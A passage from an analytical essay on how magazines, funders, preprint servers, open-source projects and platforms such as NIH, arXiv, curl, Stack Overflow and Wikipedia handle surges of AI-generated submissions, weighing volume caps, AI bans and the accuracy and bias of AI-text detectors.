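Human moderators can't do this at a reasonable price. At two minutes per article and $30 an hour, checking the batch would cost $100,000, a hundred times what the sender spent. Software can read about as cheaply as it writes, which weakens the objection, but it makes mistakes. Suppose the site uses two filters, each of which misses 10 percent of junk and wrongly rejects 3 percent of honest articles. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of the junk gets past both, and the sender loses money, but the site also rejects nearly 6 percent of honest articles. The errors probably won't be independent,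 though, since the sender can see what gets through and make more of it.

The site has other options. If it cuts the payment to $0.10, the sender breaks even when 10 percent of articles survive. If it keeps the payment at $0.50 and charges five cents per submission, the sender needs 12 percent. The site can also limit each account to ten articles. If opening an account costs the sender a dollar in fees and trouble, ten articles cost $1.10 and can earn at most $5, so 22 percent must survive. If accounts are free, the limit leaves the threshold at 2 percent.

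None of these measures depends on knowing who or what wrote an article, but a ban on AI-written articles reduces the sender's profit only to the extent that moderators can detect them.

### Caps on books, grants and papers

In the first weeks of February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about 500 machine-written stories and roughly 700 from people. The magazine pays by the word and charges no submission fee, and many who sent machine-written stories seemed to be following online advice about making money with ChatGPT. Clarkesworld already refused AI-written stories, but its editor, Neil Clarke, complained that the senders ignored this and would lie if a form asked them. On February 20 he closed submissions, in effect setting a volume cap of zero that also shut out human writers. The magazine reopened in March and kept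 its ban.

Amazon set a much looser cap in September 2023, limiting authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. It said it had seen no spike in new books and expected the limit to affect very few people. That is plausible, since three a day is more than a thousand a year. That month Amazon also began asking authors to tell the company when a book contained AI-generated text or pictures, but it did not ask them to tell readers.

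The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, limits both how many grant applications a lead researcher can submit and how much AI can be used to develop them. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. For deadlines from September 25, 2025, it accepts no more than six a year from each lead researcher, including renewals and resubmissions, with exceptions for training and conference grants. It also does not consider an application to be the applicant's original ideas if the application, or any section of it, is "substantially developed by AI". Researchers may use AI for limited help, but if NIH detects heavier use after awarding a grant, it can suspend or end the funding and refer the case for a misconduct inquiry.

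NIH can enforce the cap just by counting each researcher's applications, but to enforce its rule against applications substantially developed by AI, it has to establish how much of an application a model developed. For that, it relies on detection software and applicants' honesty. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Scientists may take such a promise more seriously than anonymous spammers would, because breaking it could end their careers.

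The cap has not kept the number of applications down. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, with small-business deadlines still to come. In most meetings, reviewers now discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications, down from about half. NIH made this change to catch up on meetings missed during the 2025 lapse in government funding. It does not say why applications have increased since, so the figures can't show how much AI contributed.

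They are consistent with a cap that few people reach. *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News, says the cap affected only 1.3 percent of applicants. Even if each of them had been sending ten applications a year, the cap would remove only about five applications for every 100 applicants. That reduction would soon disappear if the other 99 percent each submitted slightly more. The cap can still stop one researcher from submitting 40 applications.

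### arXiv raises the bar, then sets a cap

arXiv first raised its entry standard. *Attention Authors* (2025), which arXiv published on October 31 of that year, announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes its explanation that AI had made papers, especially those without new results, "fast and easy to write".

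arXiv adopted the rule in response to AI, but applies it whether or not an author used AI. A professor who spends a year writing a survey by hand must also wait for a journal to accept it. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work partly by shifting it to journal referees, who also face a surge of submissions.

arXiv also requires newcomers to find an established author who will endorse them, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes. Its one-year ban for unchecked AI output, from May 2026, catches only blatant cases. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A careful person who submits ten dull papers a month leaves no such evidence.

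Boboris reports that submissions to arXiv kept rising, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about two for every nine papers. On October 1, 2026, arXiv therefore limited everyone, in all subjects, to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. It called the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

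In the first month under the cap, arXiv received 42,152 papers, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4 percent more than in September. One month is a short test, and the increase might have been larger without the cap. But the day after the cap took effect, the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a group of five co-authors can take turns and submit ten papers a month.

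### curl stops paying

The makers of curl tried ending payments for reports of security flaws. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project began paying for these reports in April 2019, through a scheme known as a bug bounty. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, credits the bounty with 87 confirmed flaws, for which it paid more than $100,000.

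In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, as people sent in plausible reports of flaws that a model had made up. Stenberg said each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours apiece. At 5 percent, the team therefore spent at least 30 working hours for every real flaw, compared with about ten at 15 percent. Stenberg wanted to reduce the temptation to send bad reports, "Be it with AI or without AI".

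The project had already tried rules about AI. LWN, a news site about free software, describes a form that asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four answered honestly, and then people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, but banning people who used AI didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day.

curl ended its payments on January 31, 2026, and the number of reports fell substantially. The project had also changed the website where it received them, however, which may have confused some senders. On March 1 it returned to the original site, HackerOne, still without paying. Reports then climbed to about double the 2025 rate, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed share at 15 to 16 percent and judged that almost every report now involved AI.

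Removing the reward may have driven away some people who sent junk, but it doesn't explain why the remaining reports improved. When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The payments also weren't the whole cause of the original flood, since other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the same period.

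The good reports were exhausting too. By May 2026 more than one arrived each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg's wife was worried about his working hours. Stenberg calls a high volume of good reports a "much harder" challenge than the slop. In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, which Stenberg considered possibly their best decision in a long while. In October they prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first they had rated high severity since 2023.

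curl's experience separates volume from quality. The team was overloaded when most reports were false and again when many were valuable. If it had banned AI-assisted reports and people had obeyed, it would have had a quieter year, but many of those flaws might have stayed in the program for attackers with the same tools to find.

| Kind of measure | Who used it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
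| Volume cap | Clarkesworld: closed to everyone, February 2023 | Reopened in March 2023 |
| Volume cap | Amazon: three new titles a day, September 2023 | Amazon expected very few authors to be affected |
| Volume cap | NIH: six applications a year, September 2025 | Record numbers of applications in 2026 |
| Volume cap | arXiv: two new papers a month, October 2026 | Record submissions in the first month |
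| Higher entry standard | arXiv: prior peer review for computer science reviews and position papers, October 2025 | Total submissions kept rising |
| Removed reward | curl: no more bounties, from the end of January 2026 | Fewer reports at first, then more and better ones |
| AI ban | Clarkesworld, before and after its closure | Senders ignored it |
| AI ban | NIH: no applications substantially developed by AI, September 2025 | Depends on detection and applicants' promises |

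### Rules that demand effort

Discussion forums can't easily limit people to two comments a month. Some have instead tried to restore the effort that AI removed. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed a rule for LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Anyone posting text that a model wrote or edited would first have to improve it, for example by checking that its references exist and support what it says. People could still post raw output if they presented it as a sample of a model's writing.

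Gwern argues that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Like Stack Overflow, Gwern points out that readers could have asked a chatbot themselves, so a pasted answer that nobody has checked only wastes their time. Gwern wants such comments treated as spam, but opposes a ban on AI use as such.

LessWrong adopted a similar policy on March 24, 2025. As a rough guide, it asked people who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to include nothing they had not verified or did not understand. At that rate, a 600-word post would take its author at least twelve minutes, nearly five times the two and a half minutes needed to read it at 240 words a minute.

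Moderators can't see how long anyone spent on a post. They have to infer it from traces such as invented references, which better models produce less often. Time spent is also an imperfect guide to value, since a novice can work for an hour on a bad answer and an expert may need only thirty seconds to see that a model's answer is right. A rule about time spent is useful for telling well-meaning members what the forum expects, but it won't deter somebody who came to plant links.

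Volunteers who maintain Drupal, free software for building websites, have argued since ChatGPT's early months over whether they need a rule about AI. A site moderator, gisle, opened the discussion in *Do we need a policy on AI-generated content* after Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers. Another contributor, catch, saw no clear need for a special policy. The posts were worthless spam, catch argued, and how someone had produced them was "secondary except for the speed and volume".

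Gisle objected that spam meant advertising, and that many bad AI posts advertised nothing. Some people posted them to look like active contributors. Gisle also argued that deleting posts is censorship, and that moderators should do it only under clear, published rules. Catch replied that a fan who posts 3,000 nearly identical messages praising one Drupal feature is spamming, even with nothing to sell, because the messages are unsolicited, indiscriminate and sent in bulk. On this definition, the existing rule could cover AI posts once moderators had written it down properly.

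Catch later went further, calling for a duty to disclose AI use, with repeated violations treated as spam. Catch had spent over an hour reviewing a piece of code without knowing that a model had written all of it and nobody had checked it. A reviewer who thinks a person wrote odd code will try to work out what that person was thinking. Disclosure would save the time wasted doing this for unchecked model output.

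The policy Drupal's organisers drew up at a 2026 conference in Chicago combines the two ideas. Contributors must disclose significant AI use, and moderators may close a contribution if its author's only explanation is "the AI wrote it". But the main principle is that people are responsible for whatever they submit. The policy also threatens a ban for contributors who ignore earlier discussion or disappear when reviewers respond, whether or not they used AI.

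### Who a cap hurts and who gets around it

A volume cap also stops good work because it ignores quality. Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to how much its volunteers can read. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Rejected papers also count towards arXiv's limit, so an author can use up a month's allowance without publishing anything.

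A cap on submissions delays people who submit many papers, but it spreads the delay more evenly. If moderators have time for only so many papers, one person's tenth paper delays someone else's first. The harm a cap does depends on how long the work can wait. A mathematician can usually hold a third paper until next month, but a researcher who finds a third serious flaw in curl should report it immediately.

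An institution can reduce the harm by setting looser limits for people it knows. Write.as' *New rate limits on publishing* describes a daily limit for free accounts on the blogging service that starts low and rises as the account gets older. Few ordinary users should notice it, while a spammer has to wait or pay. But honest newcomers face the tightest limit, and a patient spammer can open accounts months in advance.

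Caps are weakest where one person can have many accounts. If a forum allows each account ten posts a day, someone with a thousand accounts can make 10,000. NIH has little trouble with this because it knows its applicants by name and deals with them through their universities. curl had no such protection when it tried to ban people.

Proof of personhood is meant to solve this problem without making people reveal their names. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, then gives that person a digital credential. When the person joins a website, cryptography lets the site confirm that the credential is valid and has not already been used there, without learning whose it is. The site can then apply its cap to people instead of accounts. In a well-designed scheme, two websites can't compare their records to identify users they have in common.

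People give up privacy mainly when they enrol. To prevent anyone from enrolling twice, the issuer needs something unique to each person, such as a government identity document or an iris scan. World, a project that uses iris scans, has met resistance from several governments, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to temporarily stop collecting data there. If iris data is stolen, people can't replace it as they would a password. Schemes based on documents exclude people who have none. In 2023, Clarke looked into commercial identity checks for Clarkesworld and found them too expensive for magazines and unavailable in some countries, so using them would have effectively banned writers who lived there.

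Even a perfect credential would not show who wrote a post. A person could enrol honestly and then let a model write everything, or rent the credential to a spammer. This weakens a volume cap less than it might seem, because the spammer has to pay for each rented credential and gets only one person's allowance with it.

### Volume or automation

Many institutions had a volume limit without knowing it, because writing was hard work. Now that writing is easy, they need to set the limit themselves or find another way to make junk unprofitable. The objection therefore supports rules on volume, but gives little support to rules on AI-written text. Forty grant applications from one researcher need the same number of reviewers whether a model or a team of assistants wrote them. An institution can also count submissions reliably, whereas Clarkesworld and curl both found that the people they most wanted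 to keep out would lie about using AI. An institution could still ban AI text because it is usually poor, but that argument is about quality rather than volume.

The case for restricting automated *posting* is stronger. Where accounts are free and anonymous, a cap on posts per account achieves little, and a program can open accounts and post from them far faster than a person can. Such a forum has good reason to make bots register or to block automated sign-ups, even if it doesn't mind what tools its members use to write. These rules are production-based, but they target the step that lets one person evade the cap.

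Volume caps also don't prevent a general rise in submissions, though they stop any one person from submitting far more than a fair share. If 30,000 scientists who used to submit one paper every two months now submit one a month, arXiv's workload doubles and nobody comes near the limit. arXiv would then have to find more moderators, screen more papers with software, or require more from every submitter before considering a paper.

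## AI authorship as a stand-in for poor quality

An institution that cares only about quality may still have a reason to ban AI-generated content. Judging quality is slow, and competent people disagree about the results. If most AI-generated posts are poor, and moderators can quickly tell which posts a model wrote, they can remove much of the poor material without judging any of it. AI authorship then serves as a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for poor quality. Similarly, a minimum voting age spares officials from testing each citizen's maturity.

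People who defend a ban on these grounds can admit that it will remove some good posts and leave some bad ones. Their case depends on how much more likely AI-generated posts are to be poor than other posts, and on how much easier it is to tell whether AI wrote a post than to judge its quality. Both differences have changed considerably since 2022.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. Louis Kaplow illustrated the difference with speeding laws in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour on an expressway is a rule, because legislators decide beforehand what it forbids. A law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. A rule takes more work to write, since somebody has to determine the right limit. A standard takes more work each time a court applies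 it or a driver tries to predict the court's decision. Rules therefore suit common conduct that varies little from case to case, while standards suit rare and varied conduct.

On this reasoning, a busy website has good reason to prefer a rule. Google's policy on scaled content abuse is a standard, because someone has to judge value and purpose in each case, whereas a ban on AI-written answers is decided once and applies to every later answer.

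Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) illustrates the drawbacks of such stand-ins with a restaurant that forbids dogs to keep customers from being disturbed. The rule is over-inclusive, because it keeps out a dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive, because it lets in a guest who shouts. A waiter who admits quiet dogs is applying the rule's purpose instead of the rule. That may work well if the waiter has good judgment, but Schauer pointed out that people who judge each case for themselves also make mistakes. A crude rule can be worth having if they would make more mistakes without it.

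An AI ban leads to both of Schauer's errors, as the trail site built on park data and the one written by paid paraphrasers showed. These errors alone are not enough to reject the ban, because its defenders only need to show that it would do better than moderators judging every post.

Kaplow's comparison assumes, however, that officials can easily observe whatever triggers the rule. Police can measure speed with radar, but a moderator who wants to know whether a model wrote a post has to rely on the author's word, telltale phrases, or software that estimates a probability. If establishing authorship takes as much work as judging quality, the rule loses its main advantage.

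### Forty platforms in 2025

Few large platforms used AI authorship as a proxy for poor quality in mid-2025. Gao and colleagues collected the policies of 40 platforms between April and June of that year and found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Many platforms used more than one approach.

| Approach | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Extending existing rules to AI-generated content | 25 |
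| Disclosure or labels | 18 |
| Limits on earning money from AI-generated content | 6 |
| Special restrictions on posting or sharing it | 5 |

Bans were less common than even the last row suggests. Only two of its five platforms, Stack Overflow and Yelp, banned AI-generated content sitewide. Medium, which publishes essays, kept wholly AI-generated articles out of its recommendations. The picture library Pixabay and the music service SoundCloud required users to have the legal rights to any AI-generated work they uploaded, a requirement that has little to do with quality.

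Limits on payment came closer to treating AI authorship as a proxy for poor quality. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit barred users from earning money from AI-generated content, and Gao and colleagues found that the reasons for such bans included low quality and lack of originality. YouTube's payment rule, by contrast, applies to repetitive videos whether or not their creators used AI.

Medium and Yelp relied more on showing suspected AI content to fewer people than on finding and removing all of it. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a practical response to unreliable detection, since removing a person's own writing by mistake would be unjust. Platforms offered little protection against such mistakes. Thirteen of them labelled AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described how to appeal against a wrong label. Medium allowed no appeal when it expelled someone from its payment programme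 for putting AI-generated writing behind a paywall.

### LinkedIn and Snapchat in 2026

In 2026 two large general platforms began to treat AI-generated material as a quality problem. LinkedIn told Entrepreneur that posting had grown by 14 percent in a year (*LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*). Laura Lorenzetti, LinkedIn's executive editor, said AI helped people post but also let them produce "a lot of very low-quality content". LinkedIn planned to leave poor posts online but limit how far they spread beyond the author's contacts.

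On July 30, LinkedIn added a button that lets users report that a post "seems like AI slop". According to Fortune (2026), the detection company Pangram had found that 40 percent of long posts on LinkedIn and 30 percent of short ones were wholly AI-generated. By late August, a million people had clicked the button (Fortune, 2026).

The button's wording is ambiguous, so a click could mean that the user suspects a machine wrote the post or just that they find it empty. LinkedIn's head of product, quoted in PetaPixel's *‘Seems Like AI Slop’ Button Added to LinkedIn* (2026), said the company was improving software that identifies whether a post is "AI-slop or generally low-quality content". If the software works that way, LinkedIn doesn't need to know who wrote a post, and it should treat a marketing manager's clichés the same as a chatbot's. If LinkedIn instead demoted everything a model wrote,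 Pangram's figures suggest it would hide about two in five long posts, including useful ones by people who rely on AI to put their ideas into words.

Snap used AI authorship as the trigger when it stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on July 31. It complained of "low-quality, repetitive, AI-generated content" across the internet, which treats AI authorship as a proxy for poor quality. But it also described an "enduring value" in moments that people choose to create and share themselves, a reason that would also count against recommending well-made AI videos. Snap conceded that no detection system is perfect. If it mistakes a user's real video for an AI-generated one, it stops recommending the video to strangers but doesn't remove it.

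### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow adopted the best-known ban on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The moderators available that weekend called it temporary because they doubted their right to impose a permanent policy on everyone else. The ban is still in force. By July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) prohibited all use of generative AI in posts, including asking a model to "reword" an answer the user had written.

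The moderators' original argument clearly used AI authorship as a proxy for poor quality. They wrote that ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was too low, that its wrong answers typically looked as if they might be good, and that only someone with real expertise could tell the difference after a careful read. People were posting thousands of ChatGPT answers. The moderators concluded that they had to deal with users instead of individual posts, and that they would impose sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". They knew the rule would cover some acceptable posts and thought it was justified anyway.

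This was reasonable in December 2022. But three and a half years later, the notice still had the same sentence about the average rate of correct answers and no newer measurement, although models had become far better at programming. A website that relies on a proxy should occasionally check whether it still works, especially if the policy began as an emergency measure.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study in an information systems journal, compared Stack Overflow with Reddit before and after the ban and found that answers on Stack Overflow received more upvotes afterwards, but that people wrote fewer posts and fewer newcomers contributed. The moderators would have hoped for the higher scores. The drop in participation is harder to attribute to the ban, because many programmers were starting to ask ChatGPT instead, and the comparison with Reddit may not fully correct for that.

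### Wikipedia's ban

The English Wikipedia moved more slowly. In November 2025, its editors adopted a guideline only against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On March 20, 2026, they replaced it with a much broader ban. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about AI-related problems had been overwhelming editors.

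The new guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, forbids using a model to generate or rewrite article content, because the results often violate Wikipedia's core content policies. It has two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's corrections to their own writing after checking them, and may translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance. Search Engine Journal's report on the guideline quoted wording that limited the first exception to "basic copyedits".

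| | Stack Overflow | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Began | December 2022 | March 2026, replacing a narrower guideline |
| Main reason | Too many wrong answers that look right | Text often violates core content policies |
| Polishing your own text | Forbidden if a model rewords it | Basic copyedits allowed |
| Translation | No exception | Allowed under separate guidance |
| Grounds for sanctions | Moderators believe that the user used AI | More than style; editors also consider policy violations and recent edits |

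As the last row shows, Wikipedia's ban is worded to target how text is produced, but its enforcement advice directs editors back to the quality of the text. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, and advises editors to consider whether the text complies with the core policies. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, reports that even a very high detector score is not a valid ground for speedy deletion, in which an administrator removes a page without discussion.

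Wiki Education, a non-profit organisation whose courses bring many new editors to Wikipedia, has tested how well AI authorship indicates poor quality. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes running 3,078 new articles from its courses through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles. Only 7 percent cited sources that did not exist, but more than two-thirds contained plausible statements that cited real, relevant sources without the information in them. Most of these problems were missed on a quick reading.

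The finding supports the proxy, since a software flag led to the discovery of serious faults that a tired volunteer would have missed. But Wiki Education did not report checking a matching sample of unflagged articles, and students also attach citations carelessly when they write by hand. Without that comparison, it is impossible to say how much worse the flagged articles were.

Better models had not removed the problem by autumn 2026. In *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that current models could state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually failed to connect a particular claim to a particular source. By contrast, the security reports curl received became much more reliable even as almost all of them came to involve AI. AI use therefore remains a useful proxy for poor quality longer in some tasks than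 in others, and it indicates almost nothing about quality once nearly everybody uses AI.

### Ten thousand posts

A hypothetical website receives 10,000 posts, of which models wrote 4,000 and people wrote 6,000. If 70 percent of the model-written posts and 20 percent of the human-written posts are poor, the site has 4,000 poor posts and 6,000 good ones.

A perfectly enforced AI ban removes 2,800 poor posts and 1,200 good ones, which cuts the share of poor posts from 40 percent to 20 percent. If losing a good post is as bad as keeping a poor one, the ban is worthwhile as long as more than half of the AI-generated posts are poor. Here 70 percent are, so the ban is clearly better than doing nothing. If losing a good post is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two-thirds, and the ban is only just worthwhile.

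Now suppose that better models reduce the poor share of AI-generated posts to 20 percent. The same ban, applied without error, removes 800 poor posts and 3,200 good ones. Before the ban 20 percent of all posts were poor, and afterwards 20 percent still are, so the site could have achieved the same result by deleting 4,000 posts at random.

The ban should also be compared with judging posts directly. Suppose moderators recognise 80 percent of the poor posts they read and wrongly reject 10 percent of the good ones. They could read every post, or read only the AI-generated ones and allow the rest.

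| Policy | First case: poor posts removed | First case: good posts removed | Better models: poor posts removed | Better models: good posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ban, perfectly enforced | 2,800 of 4,000 | 1,200 of 6,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 3,200 of 8,000 |
| Moderators read everything | 3,200 | 600 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Moderators read only AI-generated posts | 2,240 | 120 | 640 | 320 |

Reading every post works better than the ban in both cases, but it costs $10,000 at two minutes a post and $30 an hour. Reading only the AI-generated posts costs $4,000 and treats AI authorship as a reason to review a post rather than remove it. In the first case, this removes a fifth fewer poor posts than the ban does, but only a tenth as many good ones.

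Wiki Education does roughly this. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that its staff take flagged text out of live articles and ask the author to confirm each claim by quoting the passage that supports it. If the author can, the text may go back. The author therefore does most of the checking, which answers the complaint that a model's text takes longer to check than to produce. Wiki Education had expected a quarter of its participants to add AI-generated text to articles in the second half of 2025, but only 5 percent did. Unlike a site with anonymous users, however, Wiki Education knows its participants and can train them.

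A site can also find out which of the two cases it is in by having moderators grade a random sample of 200 removed posts without knowing who wrote them. Their estimate of the share of poor posts would usually be accurate to within about six or seven percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 70 percent from 20 percent.

### How well detectors recognise AI-generated text

The example assumed perfect detection. In 2024, Fisher and colleagues had good evidence for their view that platforms could not reliably detect AI-generated content. A 2023 study of 14 tools, cited by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found them "neither accurate nor reliable". That finding no longer holds for the best detectors on ordinary prose of reasonable length.

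Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They gathered about 2,000 human passages, including news articles, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write similar ones, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where they work. The Decoder reports that Pangram almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing on medium and long passages. Its error rates generally stayed below 1 percent even on short passages. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of longer human texts but struggled with very short ones. The choice of detector matters a great deal, since open-source tools misclassified up to 78 percent of human texts, according to BFI's summary of the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*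 (2025).

Later tests with newer models had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models, and both classified every text correctly. A perfect score on 200 human texts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 percent. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram a score of 0.98 and GPTZero 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It found that Originality.ai caught more AI text but also wrongly flagged more human text.

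Texts written before ChatGPT's release provide a particularly convincing check for false positives, because nobody could have used ChatGPT to write them. Pangram flagged none of the older student work that Wiki Education gave it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among university application essays from before ChatGPT.

According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the strongest closed general-purpose models now match specialised detectors at detecting AI-generated text, with a false positive rate near zero on 9,687 human-written documents. One of them, Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram's standard service. A site could use Sol to check the 10,000 posts in the example for about $270.

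Cheap detection is a weaker argument for using AI authorship as a proxy for poor quality than it first appears. If a model can judge for three cents who wrote a post, it can be prompted to check the post's accuracy for a similar price. The original argument was that machines could recognise authorship while only people could recognise quality, but that difference shrinks as models get better at evaluating text. Models still can't judge everything reliably. A volunteer has built a tool that compares Wikipedia's claims with their sources, and although it makes mistakes, it checks for unsupported claims, which matter more than whether AI wrote the text.

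When detection is accurate, most of the ban's errors also come from the rule itself rather than the detector. With a false positive rate of half a percent, the site in the example would wrongly flag 30 of the 6,000 human posts. The rule would remove 1,200 good AI-generated posts, or 3,200 with better models. Improving the detector would not save any of those AI-generated posts.

### Edited and disguised text

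Detectors do much worse on text that a person and a model wrote together, and on text that someone has disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had a model lightly edit abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 percent of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. Neither detector had flagged any of the older abstracts before editing. The study also put fully AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and the detectors recognised fewer than 4 percent of them.

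An honest researcher who asks a model to tidy an abstract is thus more likely to get into trouble than a cheat who spends a few minutes hiding the evidence. Somewhat more reassuringly, Wiki Education found that the smallest corrections by Grammarly, a writing tool, never triggered the AI detector Pangram, though Grammarly's more advanced features did. Accepting a few suggested commas is very different from letting a model rewrite a whole abstract, even if people call both light editing.

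Whether a flag on edited text is an error depends on the rule. If a programmer has a model reword an answer for Stack Overflow, a detector that flags it has correctly found a violation of the site's ban. The same flag on a Wikipedia editor's corrected grammar may be a false positive. A detector can't determine where the line between human and AI text should be, and detection companies draw it differently. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) selected 1,000 articles that Pangram had clearly classified, half as AI and half as human, and ran them through GPTZero. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human.

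Many detectors have a "mixed" category for partly AI-written texts, but treating a mixed result as proof of AI use is risky. In the study of admissions essays, GPTZero's false positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers counted mixed results and accepted less confident verdicts. A site that penalises people should therefore act only on the clearest category, and accept that it will miss a lot of partly AI-written work.

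### Writers whom detectors mistake for machines

The most serious objection to detectors has been that they discriminate against non-native English speakers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

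Many early detectors measured perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds each successive word. Models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine writing, but people with a limited vocabulary also choose common words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though the essays now contained words chosen by AI.

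Today's best detectors may not be as biased, since they hardly ever flag human writing. But a low overall false positive rate can hide a higher rate in a small group. If 500 of 10,000 human texts came from language learners and a detector wrongly flagged 25 of those, or 5 percent, its overall false positive rate could still be only 0.25 percent. *BAID* (2025) noted that research on the subject was still sparse and set out to test detectors for seven kinds of bias, including by dialect, age and political leaning.

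Evidence since 2023 suggests that the bias depends on circumstances such as text length and language. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in that finding, but short texts are hard for every detector. The same paper notes anecdotal evidence that people and software mistake autistic writers for machines. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English pattern. *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that differences in subject and academic field can look like an effect of language skills. This might also affect the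 2023 comparison, since the eighth-graders and exam candidates wrote different essays.

The old worry about detectors is still a good reason for a website that mostly handles short comments from an international public not to punish anyone based on a detector's result alone, but it has become much weaker for essays of a thousand words.

### Images and watermarks

Image detectors have a less consistent record. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated on the internet, including nearly 2,000 images. The image detectors scored 45 percent lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on earlier academic tests. Commercial tools did better but did not match human forensic experts. In a Microsoft study from the same year, people told real from AI-generated images only 62 percent of the time, while the company's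 own detector was right more than 95 percent of the time. Results depend heavily on whether the test images resemble those the detector learned from, and new generators appear constantly.

Watermarks and metadata avoid this problem because the tool that generates the content also marks it. Of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, nine looked for such marks and five used classifiers, with some doing both. A mark is good evidence that a particular tool produced a file, but a missing mark tells us little because marks are easy to avoid. Gao and colleagues also cite research showing that platforms often fail to label AI content even when it carries a standard mark.

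Hidden traces in chatbot text are most useful for identifying AI use by people who aren't trying to conceal it, since anyone determined to evade a ban will retype the text. Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned anyone who pastes text containing such traces from a major chatbot. A newcomer who didn't know that chatbot text is banned can then stop before anyone has to delete anything.

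The premise that nobody can detect AI-generated content is therefore out of date, but a ban will still mostly catch people who do not try to evade it. Wiki Education, which is very satisfied with Pangram, says it has no good way of knowing how much AI-written text the tool misses. Evasion also affects how well AI authorship indicates poor quality, because a ban changes who posts. Careful users may obey it and take their good AI-assisted answers elsewhere, while spammers disguise theirs. The remaining AI-generated posts could then be worse on average than those posted before the ban, and harder to find.

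### Errors in judging quality

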